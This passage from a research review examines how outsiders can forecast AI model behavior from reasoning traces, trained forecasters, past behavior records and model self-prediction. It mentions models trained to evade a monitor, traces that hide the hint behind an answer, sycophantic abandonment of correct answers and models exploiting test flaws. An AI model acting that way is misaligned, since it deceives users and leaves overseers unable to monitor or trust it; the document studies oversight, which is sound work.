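The method was first tested on three models whose traces had become less useful because earlier training had compressed them, taught them to get past a monitor, or used specially written documents, and it improved monitorability in all three. On models with ordinary traces, it made unsafe responses easier for both monitors and probes to predict. The method uses no monitor during training, which avoids teaching the model what a monitor looks for. Because it rewards information about the output, it should help most with forecasting the next action. A trace could score well by stating the answer early and still omit the hint that led to it.

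### What outsiders get to see

Anyone who runs a model with published weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, can read its whole trace. For the most capable private models, the developer decides who sees the trace and in what form. Davies and Bearman audited the disclosures of three leading developers up to mid-October 2026 and rated all three as giving only partial access to traces and to details of their models' design. A partial rating can mean that a company provides summaries instead of full traces.

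| Company | Access for outsiders | What it reports about recent models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summaries through its programming interface; AISI has assessed Astra's raw traces | A substantial fall in monitorability for Astra |
| Anthropic | Partial; says it would generally seek to share relevant design details with outside evaluators | Slightly more control over traces in Claude Mythos 5.1; some unfaithful reasoning, but less in more powerful models |
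| Google DeepMind | Partial; says it may grant evaluators raw traces for a specific purpose | Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, but with legible and informative traces |

Some evaluators have had more access under private agreements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received raw traces from the developers that took part in its pilot risk assessment in early 2026. An ordinary customer or a small auditing firm can't count on similar terms.

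Companies have reasons to keep traces private. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the model left out of its answer. Publishing traces could also make them less informative. Korbak and colleagues warn that once users can read a model's reasoning, its developer may come under pressure to train the traces to look safe, but they don't recommend for or against publishing. Davies and Bearman propose giving full access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

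All three companies publish comparisons of monitors with and without the trace, although they use different tasks and measures. According to Davies and Bearman, the monitor in these comparisons gets either the reasoning or no reasoning, never only a summary. An outsider with a summary therefore can't assume that the published gains apply. A summary may keep the plan but omit the one sentence about a hint or a doubt that a forecaster often needs. How much this hurts prediction probably depends on the behavior, as it did when Sheahan and Carroll hid traces from their grader entirely.

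Summaries can also be missing. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a certain kind of misbehavior when it has a summary and 50% when it sees only actions. If 80% of the summaries are missing at random, it will catch 58%, not much more than the 50% it would catch without summaries.

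## Forecasters trained on traces and on past behavior

A model's traces may contain patterns that predict its behavior but mean nothing to a reader. For example, a model might tend to change its answer on a rerun if it restated the question twice the first time. Someone with thousands of traces and a record of what the model did on each rerun can train another model to find such patterns.

Levy and colleagues trained *Behavior Forecasters* for two small reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. A forecaster takes one complete run (the prompt, the trace and the answer) and predicts either rerun consistency, which is how likely the reasoning model is to repeat the answer, or counterfactual sensitivity, which is how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt.

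### Turning reruns into training data

The researchers got the training labels by running the target model ten times on each prompt, so nobody had to write them by hand. For forecasts of dependence, they also ran it ten times on each version of the prompt with one part missing. The prompts came from the datasets FEVEROUS (factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia), RuleTaker (logic puzzles made of short statements) and TreeCut (math word problems, some of them unanswerable).

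If $c$ of $n$ runs gave the same answer, the repetition label for each of those runs is

$$\frac{c-1}{n-1}$$

Suppose seven of ten runs answer "true" and three answer "false". A run that answered "true" gets 6/9, or 0.67, and one that answered "false" gets 2/9, or 0.22.

For dependence, let $p$ be the share of runs that gave the original answer and $p_{-s}$ the share after part $s$ is gone. The label is

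$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p-p_{-s}}{p}\right)$$

If deleting a statement cuts the share from 0.9 to 0.3, that statement's label is 0.67. The researchers kept only prompts on which the model gave the same answer in at least 70% of its runs, so that randomness wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the deletion.

Labels based on ten runs are still rough. A model that gives an answer 70% of the time has about a 30% chance of giving it five or fewer times, or nine or more times, in ten runs. Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would therefore have a correlation below 1 with the labels.

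Each forecaster starts as a copy of the target model, with a small added network that outputs a score instead of text. Training adjusts the whole copy. When a forecaster predicts dependence, its input repeats the prompt after the trace and the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so it has information about the trace and the answer only when it reaches a statement for the second time.

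### Trained forecasters against untrained readers

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 received the same runs and estimated the same quantities. The table gives the rank correlation between forecasts and labels.

| Target model and forecast | Behavior Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, repetition | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, dependence | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
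| OLMo-3-7B-Think, repetition | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, dependence | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |

The forecasters also used less than a ten-thousandth of the readers' estimated computation. Levy and colleagues conclude that traces contain information about future behavior that ordinary reading doesn't reveal.

The comparison is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may well be true, because the forecasters learned from thousands of labeled examples and the readers had none. A forecaster that got only OLMo's prompts scored 0.348 on repetition, higher than either reader scored with the complete run. It had presumably learned which kinds of question OLMo answers consistently, and a reader with some labeled examples might have learned the same thing.

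### What the trace and the weights add

To find out what the forecasters relied on, the researchers trained versions for OLMo that lacked one ingredient or another.

| Version of the forecaster | Repetition | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, trace and answer | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.316 | 0.714 |
| Prompt only | 0.348 | 0.567 |
| Random starting weights | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| OLMo's weights kept fixed, only the added network trained | 0.475 | 0.245 |

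Adding the trace to the prompt and answer raised the repetition score from 0.316 to 0.568, but raised the dependence score only from 0.714 to 0.723. Levy and colleagues write that removing the trace hurts both tasks substantially, but in their results the drop is substantial only for repetition.

The gain of 0.009 on dependence could easily be chance, since each score comes from a single training run. Two versions with the same usable information scored 0.578 and 0.567, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. One version had only the prompt, and the other had the prompt, trace and answer but no second copy of the prompt, so it too should have had to score each part before reaching the trace.

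The tasks may differ because a trace can show the model hesitating or trying several approaches, which suggests that another run might end differently, while the problem itself often shows which statement matters. If only one rule in a logic puzzle mentions kindness and the question is whether Anne is kind, deleting that rule will probably change the answer, whatever the trace contains. An auditor whose provider hides traces would therefore lose much of the ability to forecast whether the model will repeat its answer, but probably little of the ability to forecast which statements the answer depends on in tasks like these.

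Starting from OLMo's weights instead of random ones raised the scores from 0.477 to 0.568 and from 0.534 to 0.723. But a network with random weights has to learn language from a few thousand prompts, so any pretrained model would have had a head start. No forecaster started from a different pretrained model, so it's unclear whether the target's own weights are needed. Those weights alone aren't enough. When the researchers simply asked OLMo to read its own runs and make the forecasts, it scored at most 0.159 on repetition and 0.226 on dependence.

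### New kinds of question

The forecasters did much worse on datasets they had not trained on. The table compares three forecasters for OLMo: one trained on all three datasets, one trained on only two, and the second forecaster after up to about 600 steps of further training on the dataset it had not seen.

| Forecast and dataset | All three | Other two only | After retraining | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
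|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, FEVEROUS | 0.580 | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| Repetition, RuleTaker | 0.627 | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
| Repetition, TreeCut | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.058 | −0.043 |
| Dependence, FEVEROUS | 0.660 | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.574 |
| Dependence, RuleTaker | 0.668 | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.601 | 0.649 |
| Dependence, TreeCut | 0.840 | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.775 |

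Before retraining, the forecaster did worse than both readers in five of the six rows. On RuleTaker, its forecasts of repetition were no better than guessing. Even with full training, it beat the readers on repetition by a wide margin only on RuleTaker, and Opus did slightly better on FEVEROUS.

Smaller changes hurt performance less. A forecaster trained on all of FEVEROUS except the claims about numbers still beat both readers on those claims.

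Levy and colleagues also retrained a dependence forecaster to predict whether OLMo's answer would change without a hint. It scored 0.800, compared with 0.768 for Opus and 0.668 for GPT-5.4. Traces often omit a hint's influence, but Opus and GPT-5.4 could see the hint in the prompt. That may be why they did much better here than on repetition.

### Records of past behavior

Forecasts can also use a table of how often a model has done something before. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured the behavior of 12 models on nine public tests, each divided into conditions. In a test of sycophancy, for example, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They compared ways of predicting a model's rates under conditions held out for testing.

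| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own statement, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own prediction, given its record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's prediction, given the same record | 0.28 |
| Average rate of the other models under the same conditions | 0.53 |

Showing a model the exact test questions raised its self-prediction score to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself worked at least as well, with a score of 0.28. Models also expected less harmful behavior from themselves than from AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points when they had only a description.

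The best forecast used tests of other models under the same conditions and no information about the model in question. It works only where models behave alike. The correlation was 0.89 for exploiting flaws in a test but −0.09 for agents' violations of company policy, where models differ most. For behaviors that models share, an artifact is worth requesting only if it predicts better than this baseline.

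### Training a model to predict itself

The models in that comparison had not been trained to predict themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues began much of the current research on such training. They asked a model, for example, what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be, and it had to answer without writing any reasoning. Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, its accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

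The training did not work for longer replies. Models did no better than the simple guess at predicting the tone of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suspect that a trained model predicts itself by internally computing the start of its reply and then reading off the property, which could work for one word but not for a whole story.

*Would this change your answer?* applied the idea to ordinary conversations, using its experiments with edited prompts as training data. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B were each trained on about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change what the model had just done. Both improved substantially on new cases, including conversations from a different source and questions about hints, which were not in the training data.

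In one test, users had stated an opinion about who was at fault in a dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model rarely predicted a change, and even after training it did so in only 11% of the cases where the answer changed.

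On new investigations, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript and had no training on the task. An outsider with only the transcript and a strong general model could therefore have forecast about as well.

### Does a model know more about itself than others can learn?

A model that predicts its own behavior well may have learned to do so only from its training examples, as an outsider could. It has *privileged access* if it also uses information about itself that an outsider with the same examples lacks. To test for this, Binder and colleagues trained one model on examples of its own behavior (the *self-trained* model) and a second model on the same examples (the *cross-trained* model). If the self-trained model predicts that behavior better, privileged access is a possible explanation.

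Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran a similar test in which models had to predict how an answer to an exam question would change without a hint. *Would this change your answer?* repeated the test with its more varied edits. The results conflict:

| Study and target model | What the models predicted | Self-trained | Cross-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
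| Binder and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Properties of short replies | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues, GPT-4o | Properties of short replies | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Binder and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | Whether a hint or challenge sways the answer | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | Effect of varied edits | No advantage | |

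The last two rows are the most puzzling, because both studies paired Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that varied questions may require more data. Both models first have to learn how the target generally behaves, and they may not have gotten past that stage with about 24,000 examples.

The length of the replies may matter too. The successes involved a single word or letter, which a model might be able to compute internally before answering, while the varied edits usually concerned full replies, which it probably can't compute in advance. But this doesn't explain why Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would be swayed.

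The self-trained model could also have an advantage without self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or learning tendencies, and that this alone could make each one better at predicting its own outputs. Binder and colleagues tested in both directions, which rules out the possibility that one model is simply more capable, but doesn't rule out these differences as the explanation.

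Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that similarity to the target model matters. They trained several models to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. The older Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama 3.1 70B generally did worse. An outsider without access to the target model might therefore be able to use a closely related one instead.

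*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows why the comparison with an outsider is necessary. It reexamines experiments in which models correctly predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues' test avoids this problem, but note that a model could pass it by simulating itself, without monitoring its internal states in any stronger sense. That distinction matters for theories of introspection, but a forecaster needs only the correct prediction.

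Evidence from models without this training is also mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in leading models, though this access doesn't transfer readily between tasks. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' explanations of themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models. The evidence is strongest for short, simple replies, which are also easy to get by running the model.

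### Training changes the model being predicted

A model that learns to predict itself may start to behave differently, which makes its training examples out of date. Blandfort and Pawar found this when they trained four models on the models' own records. The predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that predictions can track such changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effect of removing part of a prompt, using labels from the original Qwen, and penalized changes in its other behavior, though some occurred anyway. On questions about hints where the new and original behavior differed, the trained model's predictions matched its new behavior 79% of the time, although every label described the original behavior. Without the penalty, predictions fit the original model better.

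The effect persisted when all the labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose behavior matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases, although the predictions were less accurate overall. Guo and colleagues think the labels must agree often enough with the model's behavior during training, but one of their experiments, which varied the learning rate, is evidence against this explanation.

A developer that releases the trained model would benefit, because the model's predictions about itself could stay accurate through later training. For an auditor who trains a copy, the predictions may match the copy's behavior instead of that of the model people are using. Penalizing changes in behavior during training reduces the difference between the copy and the original. *Would this change your answer?* tested such a penalty on Qwen3-8B. The model's behavior on ordinary prompts stayed almost the same, and its forecasts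 got neither better nor worse.

### What an outsider would need

Building a Behavior Forecaster takes many runs of the target model. For repetition, Levy and colleagues used 4,500 prompts, or 45,000 runs. Dependence takes far more runs because each removable part of a prompt needs its own ten. Their 281 test prompts averaged 58 removable parts. If the rest were similar, the full set of 5,628 prompts required more than three million runs, each up to 8,000 tokens long. Training the forecaster took less than a day on four high-end chips.

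An outsider can collect answers through a public service, but forecasts of repetition also need the trace, which many providers show only as a summary. The runs should use the same sampling settings as the deployed model. Training the target to predict itself also requires its weights or a fine-tuning service, such as the one Binder and colleagues used for OpenAI's models.

Training a forecaster makes sense when the same kind of question comes up many times. A bank that uses one model on thousands of similar loan applications could use a forecaster to decide which answers a person should check. For a single application, rerunning the model ten times takes less computation and is more reliable. New types of application, or an update to the model, would require new runs of the model and probably more training for the forecaster.
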